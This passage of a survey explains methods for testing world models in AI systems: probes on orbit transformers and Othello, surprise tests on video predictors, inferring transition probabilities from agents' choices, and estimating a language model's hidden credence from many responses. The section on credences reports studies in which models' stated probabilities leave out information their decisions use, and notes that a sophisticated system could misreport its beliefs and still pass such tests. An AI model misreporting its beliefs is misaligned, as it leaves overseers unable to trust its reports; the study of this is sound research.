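2. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1. Pick 100 inputs and label each according to its state. Repeat this with fresh labels until there are 100 small datasets.
3. Take a fresh copy of the network for each dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, to predict the labels.
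4. Run all 100 copies on the same new inputs.
5. Take pairs of these inputs and count how often a copy gives both the same label.

Because the labels are random, a network can only benefit from grouping the inputs in the right way, not from remembering facts from its training. The probe measures whether the network's extrapolations, taken together, follow the states. It doesn't mark any single extrapolation as right or wrong, since the examples may fit several.

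Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the label that the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$ gives to input $x$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the state of $x$. The inductive bias towards respecting state, or R-IB, is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same label:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

The inductive bias towards distinguishing state, or D-IB, is the probability that two inputs in different states get different labels:

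$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

Suppose an assessor fine-tunes ten copies of a network on the five-position line and gets these invented labels.

| Input | Position | Labels from the ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| right, right, left | 2 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| right, right | 3 | 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 |

The inputs in the top two rows share a state, and their labels agree in nine copies out of ten (all but the seventh), so R-IB for this pair is 0.9. "Right" and "right, right" are in different states, but their labels agree in seven copies out of ten, so D-IB for that pair is 1 − 0.7, or 0.3. A real assessment averages over many pairs.

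The D-IB of 0.3 is too low, which means the network's predictions for positions 2 and 3 are more alike than the labels justify. A learner that recovered every label would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0.5, because two states with independent random labels get the same label half the time. A learner that gave every input the same label would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, and one that guessed at random would score 0.5 on both.

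Vafa and colleagues publish rescaled scores, which can't be compared with these raw numbers. According to the caption of their results, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. (Their appendix states the end points the other way round, but also says that larger values mean a stronger bias towards the state.)

For continuous states the method compares numbers instead of labels. It measures how well a fine-tuned copy's output for one input predicts its output for another, averaged over the datasets:

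$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\min_{h \in \mathcal H}\, \mathbb E_D\big[\ell\big(h(\hat m_D(x_i)),\, \hat m_D(x_j)\big)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ measures the prediction error and $\mathcal H$ is a set of permitted ways to convert one output into the other. Because of the minus sign, higher values mean better predictability. The assessor calculates the same quantity for an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state directly. If the network extrapolates from the state, then whenever the oracle's outputs on two inputs are highly predictable from each other, the network's should be too. On a graph of the network's values against the oracle's, the points would lie along the diagonal.

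### Planets without Newton

The best-known application is to planetary orbits. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in unseen solar systems ($R^2 > 0.9999$). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

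Vafa and colleagues used Newtonian mechanics as the candidate world model. For the probe, they made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with outputs that were linear functions of the Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The results for the fine-tuned copies were far from the diagonal. The copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

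A more concrete test used the force of gravity, which is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ under Newton's law, where $m_1$ is the mass of the planet, $m_2$ is the mass of the star and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples, which they call galaxies.

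| Galaxy | Size of the force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\frac{1.45 + \sin(1/\sin(r-0.24))}{m_2 + 1/r}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 1/m_1 + 8569.2)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether. An oracle with access to the true state recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the data were sufficient. But these formulas aren't evidence that the transformer computes such laws, because symbolic regression returns a formula for whatever data it is given, and this search could use sines, cosines and exponentials. The table does show that no simple law, and certainly not Newton's, fits the transformer's predictions across samples.

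Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the 450 positions in an orbit and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked it to fill in the rest without telling it that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The test was much smaller than the full probe, with five solar systems and no fine-tuning, and it required the models both to recognise the quantity and to calculate it.

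### The line and Othello

Vafa and colleagues used the finite version of the probe to test five kinds of network on the five-position line and on Othello. RNNs, LSTMs and the two Mamba networks carry a running summary from token to token, while a transformer accesses the earlier tokens directly. Each cell below gives the rescaled score of an untrained network, then the score of the same kind of network after training to predict the next token.

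| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

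On the line, every trained network's top prediction was always legal, but only the LSTM came near a good score on both measures. Scores were high for lines with few positions and dropped as positions were added. The transformer consistently did worst. The high scores on short lines show that a network can do well on the probe after fine-tuning.

In Othello, the state is the whole board. When two sequences from ordinary games lead to the same board, they nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by recognising reordered moves. Vafa and colleagues therefore used 210 openings that all contained the same ten moves. On these, the trained transformer did no better than an untrained one, with the same R-IB and a lower D-IB.

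They suspected that the trained networks were grouping boards by which moves were legal. To check, they separated pairs of different boards with the same legal moves from pairs with different legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on the others, and all five networks scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a Mamba network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board but one with exactly the right legal moves. This is consistent with a network that keeps only as much of the board as it needs for its next prediction.

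Training can still help a network that scores low on the probe. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks to predict properties of the board, such as which colour had more pieces. On that task the trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%, although their R-IB scores were equal. The paper reports that networks with better probe scores adapted better to such tasks. As support, it gives correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 for the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), but omits their signs. The published scores of all ten networks give correlations with accuracy of about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 on the three tasks, so a higher ratio went with worse performance. One untrained RNN strongly influences these correlations, because its ratio is about 23 and no other exceeds 5. Even so, the Othello results don't support using this ratio to predict how well a network will adapt.

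The scores also depend on the test settings. When Vafa and colleagues raised the number of fine-tuning examples on Othello from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. An assessor can compare two systems' scores only if the datasets and the amount of fine-tuning are the same.

### Transformers that do find Kepler and Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit transformer had failed, looking first at how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token with its own randomly chosen starting vector. Neighbouring bins therefore started out no more related than distant ones, and the transformer only partly learned from data which bins were close together. When Liu and colleagues used a linear function to predict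 the coordinates from the learned vectors, the $R^2$ was about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Because the force depends on distance, a transformer that can't recover distances accurately is unlikely to recover the force.

The trouble was that the bins were too fine for the amount of data. In small experiments with sine waves, the part of the map that the network failed to learn followed

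$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. By this formula, twice as many bins require about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality. In larger experiments, extra data helped less and less, while cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a great deal. But bins that are too coarse make the predictions imprecise.

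The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the network fed its own predictions back in, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

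The resulting network still wasn't Newtonian. When the network was given the last 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the shape of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian model, because the network seems to fit a curve to the past positions and extend it. They then limited the network to the last two positions, which are enough for Newtonian mechanics because they also give the velocity. The probe then recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the ellipse with only about 0.9. The Keplerian network made more accurate long-range predictions, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would have discarded the Newtonian one.

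Some of this match may be trivial in the sense that Li and colleagues describe. Each component of the force is roughly proportional to a weighted sum of three successive positions, so a network that holds the last two positions and its prediction for the next contains most of what a linear probe needs to recover the force. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler world than the original, with one planet, one time interval and the same gravitational pull from the sun in every orbit. The force on the planet (per unit of mass) depended only on its position, so the network did not need to infer a mass.

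### Does fine-tuning destroy what it measures?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, criticise the test because fine-tuning changes the network's weights. A poor result could mean that the network never had the information or that fine-tuning removed it. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which leaves the network unchanged, on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range. The probe gave forces that correlated at 0.91 with the true ones. A linear function of the raw inputs gave only 0.45, so the probe was finding something that the network had computed. The correlation was 0.65 after fine-tuning only the last layer and 0.05 after fine-tuning the whole network.

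They also found that after fine-tuning, the deeper layers carried less information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star, but just as much about mass. Every star in their copy of the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and they argue that such narrow data led the network to drop information that was no longer needed. This explanation fits the experiment on our solar system, which has only one star. It fits the symbolic regressions less well, because Vafa and colleagues describe that dataset as covering stars of many masses.

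Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, where the original networks predicted badly, linear probes on the unchanged networks reached correlations of about 0.2 with the total internal energy. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, but Internò and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned network had learned the new task from scratch.

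Their own result for orbits does not fully recover Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 leaves about a sixth of the variation unexplained, and the formula they extracted contained a $1/r^2$ term plus a remainder that they treat as noise. Both their finding and that of Vafa and colleagues can be true of the same transformer, because a linear probe shows that information about force is present in the activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network builds on that information when it learns something new.

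Liu and colleagues changed only the input format, the noise and the context length, and trained ordinary transformers whose activations contain accurate forces. This result weakens conclusions about transformers in general more than the other conclusions from the original experiment. The conclusion about the original orbit transformer still holds, though it is narrower than it first appeared. That network did not extrapolate from Newtonian states when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, plausibly because its map of space was poor. A low score on the test can no longer count as proof that a network lacks the information.

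Neither reply settles how much of the low score comes from the fine-tuning. The oracle's success doesn't settle it either, because the oracle receives the true state and has no earlier training to lose. A natural next experiment would be to run the inductive bias probe on Liu and colleagues' own networks, which they didn't do. If a network with accurate internal forces still failed after the same fine-tuning, the procedure would be at fault. If it passed, the low score would be stronger evidence against the original transformer.

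## Testing systems that produce images or actions

A video predictor or a game-playing agent can't report in words whether a ball still exists after it rolls behind a wall, and an assessor can't give either system a statement to accept or reject. But a candidate world model still implies what such a system should predict and what it should do when it pursues a goal.

### Surprise at impossible events

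Developmental psychologists have the same difficulty with babies. In a violation-of-expectation test, they show an infant two nearly identical scenes, one of which includes something physically impossible, such as a ball vanishing behind a screen. If the infant looks longer at the impossible scene, they infer that it expected the ball to keep existing. Researchers can test a video predictor the same way by measuring its prediction error instead of looking time.

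Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this test to V-JEPA, a network from Meta with two main parts. An encoder turns video frames into vectors, and a predictor estimates the vectors for parts of the video that it has not received. In training, the missing parts are mostly large blocks of the picture. In the test, the network receives a few frames and predicts the vectors for the frames that follow. Its surprise at time $t$ is

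$$S_t = \lVert \text{predicted vectors} - \text{actual vectors} \rVert_1$$

where the bars mean adding up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. If the network predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the encoder turns the real frames into (0.5, 0.4), the surprise is 0.3 + 0.5, or 0.8. The assessor averages this over the whole clip and does the same for the matching clip. The network passes a pair if the impossible clip has the higher average, and its score is the share of pairs it passes. Guessing gives 50%.

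V-JEPA predicts vectors instead of pixels, so it doesn't have to predict exactly how every leaf moves. But if the encoder discards a change, that change can't increase the prediction error. For example, a network whose encoder ignored colour would not detect a ball turning from red to blue.

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, which uses simulated scenes; 66% on GRASP, a larger simulated set that covers more physical principles; and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. Garrido and colleagues also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and asked two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to name the impossible clip. All three models did little better than untrained networks.

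The averages combine very different results for different principles. A smaller V-JEPA clearly beat untrained networks on object permanence (things don't appear or vanish) in all three sets. It did not significantly beat them on collisions or colour changes in GRASP, or on solidity in either GRASP or InfLevel-lab. The evidence therefore supports a local world model that covers whether objects persist but not how they interact. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions may be too rare in the training videos, and that a system may need to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

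### Comparing the network with people

IntPhys also has a private test set, and an earlier study had collected online workers' judgements on it. The table gives error rates for the largest V-JEPA and for those workers.

| Principle | V-JEPA, pairs | People, pairs | V-JEPA, single clips | People, single clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.3% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Constant shape | 0.0% | 14.5% | 21.9% | 26.0% |
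| Continuous motion | 0.1% | 30.0% | 29.7% | 38.0% |

For single clips, the error rate is the chance that a possible clip ranks as more surprising than an impossible one. V-JEPA does much worse on single clips than on matched pairs because some scenes are harder to predict than others, even when nothing impossible happens. In the public IntPhys clips on object permanence, the impossible event raised V-JEPA's average surprise by about 0.008, on a total of about 0.57. Surprise varied more than that between clips of the same kind (the standard deviations were 0.012 and 0.016). Comparing the two clips in a matched pair cancels out the difficulty of the scene and leaves the small effect of the impossible event. For single clips, Garrido and colleagues got better results from a clip's highest surprise than from its average.

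The network's lead over people is less impressive than it looks in the table. Adults were wrong about three in ten of the clips that test whether objects can teleport, though they surely know that objects can't. IntPhys 2, a later version of the test, attributes lower human scores on the original to its artificial sliding walls, so the errors probably reflect the clips more than people's beliefs about objects.

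### How a system can pass without any physics

The impossible clip in a pair may also differ from the possible one in ways unrelated to physics. If it contains more movement, it will be harder to predict, and a network could pass by reacting to movement alone. Untrained networks are a useful check because they have learned nothing about objects. In GRASP, they averaged 58% on clips about whether objects need support, so part of any network's score on those clips may come from such differences.

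Garrido and colleagues found a stronger case in InfLevel-lab. Its clips about gravity and solidity begin with a separate scene that shows any alteration to a container, such as a cup's missing bottom. V-JEPA's memory is too short to include that scene, so the researchers relabelled the clips as if every container were ordinary. V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of untrained networks. In the possible version of the relabelled gravity clips, the object drops into the cup and nothing more happens, whereas in the impossible version it falls through and bounces on the table. A bouncing object is harder to predict, whether or not the network has learned anything about cups.

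A better design uses four clips. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes a ball that rolls down a path with or without a brick in its way. The ball should change course if the brick is there and roll straight on if it isn't, so each kind of motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. Suppose a system reacts only to appearances, and its surprise is 2 for straight motion and 5 for a change of course, plus 1 if a brick is in the picture.

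| Setting | Ball rolls straight on | Ball changes course | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick in the path | 3 (impossible) | 6 (possible) | fails |
| No brick | 2 (possible) | 5 (impossible) | passes |

This system scores exactly 50%. So does any other system whose surprise is one amount for the setting plus another for the motion, because it finds the same motion more surprising in both settings, and that motion is impossible in only one of them. A system can score higher only if its surprise depends on the combination of setting and motion. The design can't exclude every shortcut, though. If the animation flickered where the ball overlaps the brick, the flicker would also depend on the combination, and a system could score higher by reacting to it.

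### The harder benchmark

IntPhys 2 contains 1,416 clips of about ten seconds each, with realistic lighting and both fixed and moving cameras. Objects stay out of sight for longer than in earlier datasets. Three people judged whether each clip was plausible after watching ten normal ones, and their majority vote counted as the human answer. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| System | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
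|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | not reported | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The models' scores on the main set are inflated, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. When the video predictors had to judge single clips, as the people did, they scored even closer to chance. The results date from August 2025 and don't cover later models.

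V-JEPA's fall from 98% to 54% has at least two explanations. Its expectations about objects may hold only in simple scenes, or it may not retain information about an object that stays hidden for too long. V-JEPA processes three or four seconds at a time, and Bordes and colleagues consider memory a notable factor. If the network no longer represents a hidden ball, it can't register surprise when the ball fails to reappear, even if it otherwise expects balls to persist. An assessor could distinguish these explanations by showing the same event with the object hidden for different lengths of time, starting at half a second. A score that starts high and falls as the hiding time increases would suggest a memory limit, while a score that is low throughout would suggest that the network doesn't have the expectation at all.

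Results on the original benchmark also give some reason to doubt that only networks built like V-JEPA can pass. Garrido and colleagues tested only one pixel-prediction model, which scored close to chance. Bordes and colleagues class Cosmos with the pixel predictors because its developers built it to generate video, and it scored 85% on the same benchmark.

### What an agent's choices reveal

Surprise tests need a system that makes predictions, but many agents have only a policy, a rule that turns what they have observed into an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" has become ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem based on this idea in *General agents contain world models*.

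In their setting, a world model is a list of transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, each giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent observes the state fully and doesn't choose at random. It accepts goals made of steps, such as "reach the door, then press the button", and either-or goals. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest alternative.

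The agent must also be competent. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that an assessor can then estimate any transition probability $p$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error is at most about 0.11 when the true probability is 0.35 and the agent has no failures up to depth 41. A failure rate of 50% raises this limit to 0.15, while increasing the depth to 401 with no failures lowers it to 0.03. An agent that can handle long goals must therefore have learned accurate probabilities, even if it often fails.

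### A query with numbers

Take the five-position line again, but make position 3 slippery, so that "right" succeeds there with probability 0.35 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts at position 1. The assessor doesn't have the figure of 0.35, and offers this goal:

- either "stay" first, and later fail on the first two attempts to leave position 3 by moving right,
- or move "right" first, and later succeed on the first attempt.

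The first move only shows which alternative the agent has picked. Two failures in a row have a probability of 0.65², or 0.42, which is higher than the other alternative's 0.35, so the best agent stays. The assessor then requires three failures instead of two. Their probability is only 0.27, so the best agent now moves right.

Let $p$ be the unknown probability of success. If the agent chooses as well as possible, its two choices show that

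$$(1-p)^3 < p < (1-p)^2$$

which is true only for $p$ between about 0.32 and 0.38. The assessor has found the probability to within a few hundredths from two opening moves. This kind of query comes from Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, who shows that longer runs of successes and failures narrow the range further.

Richens and colleagues count successes in their proof. The agent can start with one action and aim for at most $k$ successes in $n$ attempts, or start with another and aim for more than $k$. For 20 attempts and a success probability of 0.35, the chances of achieving each goal are as follows.

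| $k$ | At most $k$ successes | More than $k$ successes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | more |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | more |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | at most |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | at most |

The best agent changes sides between $k=6$ and $k=7$, so the probability of success must be between about 0.33 and 0.38. An agent with a failure rate of 20% has to change sides in the same place, because the wrong choice at $k=6$ would give it only 72% of the best available chance of success. An agent with a failure rate of 30% could choose either side at $k=6$, so the estimate is less precise.

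These goals are unwieldy because 20 attempts can produce more than a million different sequences of outcomes, and each sequence is a separate alternative. Cifuentes' queries have only two alternatives. He also extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. Above that rate, an agent could toss a coin at every either-or choice and reveal nothing.

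Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not cover agents that are good only at goals they must reach with their next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an assessor can recover nothing about the probabilities from such an agent. They construct one whose choices are optimal whatever the probabilities are. The theorem also allows large relative errors for rare events, so a capable agent may never have learned that a step fails once in ten thousand attempts.

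The theorem also does not show how the agent stores the probabilities or whether it plans with them. The policy contains them in the sense that someone could calculate them from it. A vast table of goals and actions would satisfy the theorem as well as an internal simulator would. To find out which the agent uses, the assessor has to examine the agent's internals, as researchers have done with game-playing networks.

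The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so it recovers the true probabilities rather than the agent's beliefs about them. This is its biggest limitation for someone who wants to find out what an agent believes. Suppose an agent wrongly treats the slippery step as succeeding 60% of the time. It would prefer one success (0.6) to two failures (0.16), and the assessor would correctly infer that the agent acts on a probability above 0.38. This inference assumes instead that the agent chooses well according to its own model. Richens and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the same method recovers the agent's model, errors included. But the assessor has then assumed that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove. The agent might also have accurate expectations but plan badly, in which case its choices would misrepresent those expectations.

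Oddly, Cifuentes' extension to agents that can't observe the full state holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states, which the agent can reach without knowing it. After its first move, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random for as long as necessary. Cifuentes points out that the result might not hold if there is a time limit or if the goals are stated in terms of what the agent observes.

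### Running the model beside the world

If a system predicts the results of actions, the assessor can compare its predictions with what happens. Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*, do this for Atari-style games. They save the game at some point, choose a short series of actions, and run it twice from there, once in the real game and once in the agent's model. They then compare events, score, lives lost and the movements of the player and other objects. With $N$ such trials, the accuracy is

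$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{d(\text{predicted}_i, \text{observed}_i) \le \epsilon\}$$

where $d$ measures the difference between the two outcomes and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference that still counts as a match.

The choice of actions matters more than the formula. Shindo and colleagues distinguish replaying recorded games from branching, which means changing one or more actions and running the real game again. Suppose every recording of a submarine game shows the player surfacing when oxygen runs low. A model that had only learned "low oxygen, then the surface" would predict these recordings perfectly. If the assessor replaced "up" with "down", the model would still predict the surface, but the real submarine would sink. Branching is the stricter test because it checks whether the model's predictions depend on the actions in the right way.

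The model in this experiment consists of rules that a person can read, so the experiment doesn't test beliefs stored in vectors. But the comparison uses only outcomes, so it works equally well on a neural network that predicts the results of actions. The assessor first has to convert the network's predictions into outcomes, and a poor conversion could look like a false belief. Long runs also need care because small errors build up, as they did in Liu and colleagues' predictions of orbits. If the environment is random, the assessor has to repeat each run and compare frequencies.

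### Choosing a test

A system's inputs and outputs limit which tests are possible. A video predictor that takes no actions as input can be given only a surprise test. An agent that accepts goals but makes no predictions can be tested only on its choices. Rollouts (runs of the model beside the real environment) require a system that predicts what actions will do. When more than one test is possible, the choice should depend on the claim being assessed. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that people often confuse: that a model's predictions are plausible, that they change correctly with the action, and that they improve an agent's decisions.

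Suppose a company claims that its household robot expects a cup to fall when pushed off a table. If the robot has a video predictor, matched clips of falling and hovering cups can test whether it expects unsupported cups to fall, but not what it expects its own push to do. To test that, the assessor can run the same pushes through the predictor and a real or simulated arm, including some that stop short of the edge, and compare the results. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the robot acts on these predictions, since its policy may be a separate network that never uses them. To check, the assessor can ask the robot to reach a target without breaking the cup, and let it choose between a short route that pushes past the cup and a longer one that avoids it. If the predictor gives the cup a 90% chance of falling on the short route and the robot still takes it, either the robot plans badly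 or two parts of the system treat the same cup differently.

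## Inferring one degree of belief from many responses

A language model can report the probability of an uncertain fact, rate how likely it is, accept or refuse a bet on it, and make a decision that depends on it. These responses may disagree; the model might report a 15% chance that a patient has kidney disease, then refuse a bet that would be favourable at 15%. An assessor who takes one response as the model's credence has no obvious reason to prefer it to the others. The assessor can instead treat every response as a noisy measurement of one hidden credence, and test whether that credence predicts the model's other responses.

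### Why payoffs made for people transfer poorly

Economists who want to learn someone's credence often pay that person according to a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by reporting the credence they hold. Under the quadratic rule, a person who reports probability $q$ loses $(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $q^2$ if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 0.7 who reports 0.7 expects to lose 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Reporting 0.9 raises the expected loss to 0.25.

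Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt about bets applies here too, since a language model may not care about the money. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, add that a simulated reward is hard to make credible. When they told models that a squared-error rule would apply, the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as when the question was simply repeated, while those from Llama 4 Scout changed much more. Stating a scoring rule in a prompt may do no more than reword the question.

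The size of a model's bet can indicate its confidence even when the money is fictional. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), betting improved accuracy only slightly, and the gain was not statistically significant, but bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time and small bets much less often. Developers can also use a scoring rule as a reward in training, which, unlike the fictional coins, changes the model's weights. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five rules that all favour honest reports, and forecasters trained with different rules behaved differently.

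Yamin and colleagues therefore look for two conditions that a reported credence should satisfy whatever the model's preferences. First, the report should contain all the information about the outcome that the model used in its decision. Suppose a model reports 30% for a hundred patients but diagnoses only some of them as ill. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model's decisions used information that its reports left out. Second, as the reported credence rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that have better results if the patient is ill.

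The study tested four model settings on four medical tasks, asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations so that one answer couldn't influence the other. All 16 combinations of setting and task failed the first condition. Most failures were small: adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. Only one combination clearly violated the second condition. Passing both would not prove honesty, because a sufficiently sophisticated system could misreport and still pass.

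### One hidden number behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder don't start from any single report. They infer a latent credence, $z$, from many responses and use it to predict others. Their September 2026 study covers three subjects, with 500 cases in each:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a profile from a US health survey;
- whether a particular player is a werewolf in a game of Werewolf, where some players hide their role and the others try to identify them from the discussion;
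- whether people in one condition of a social-science experiment gave higher answers on average than people in the other.

For every case, each model gave 16 responses. The kidney-disease versions were as follows.

| Type of response | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | a number between 0 and 1 |
| Range of probabilities | 1 | one of five ranges |
| Likelihood rating | 1 | from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
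| Plain decision | 1 | screen the patient or not |
| Decision with a stated threshold | 4 | screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Bet | 4 | win 4 points if the patient is ill, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with stated error costs | 4 | missing a case costs 4 times as much as a needless screening |

The last three rows match. A bet that wins $r$ points or loses one is worth taking if the probability of winning exceeds $t = 1/(r+1)$, and the same threshold applies if a missed case is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder set $r$ to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

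They assume that $z$ affects each yes-or-no response $a_j$ through a simple link:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(z)$ is $\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$, the logarithm of the odds. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. A larger $\beta_j$ makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper. The model's effective threshold is the value of $z$ at which $\operatorname{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The numerical probability varies randomly around $z$, which fixes the scale of $z$.

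The test then has four steps, which Smolin and Wilder repeat for each model and subject.

1. Fit the links, and the overall distribution of $z$, on about 64% of the cases. Another 16% determine when to stop fitting.
2. Take a new case from the remaining 20% and look at only some of the responses, such as the three reports of probability.
3. Use Bayes' rule to infer which values of $z$ would make those responses likely.
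4. Predict the other responses, such as the 13 decisions, and compare them with what the model actually did.

### A threshold decision with numbers

For example, suppose a model is instructed to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%, and the fitted link has the invented values $\alpha = 4.16$ and $\beta = 3$. The effective threshold is then also 20%. The model screens 26% of the time if $z$ is 0.15, and 83% of the time if $z$ is 0.30.

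Suppose for simplicity that $z$ can only be 0.15 or 0.30, and that the two values are equally common. If the model chooses to screen, then by Bayes' rule the probability that $z$ is 0.30 rises from 50% to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.26), or about 76%.

The assessor can now predict the response to a bet that wins two points and loses one. If the link for this bet has the same steepness and an effective threshold of 33.3%, the model accepts it 4% of the time when $z$ is 0.15 and 39% of the time when $z$ is 0.30. The screening decision raises the predicted chance of acceptance from 21% to 30%. The test uses several responses because one yes-or-no response provides little information about $z$.

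### How well the predictions worked

Smolin and Wilder measured success with a concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction ranks in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in responses ($R^2$). Weaker models scored much lower. In the strongest models, the decisions also switched at a nearly sharp threshold in $z$.

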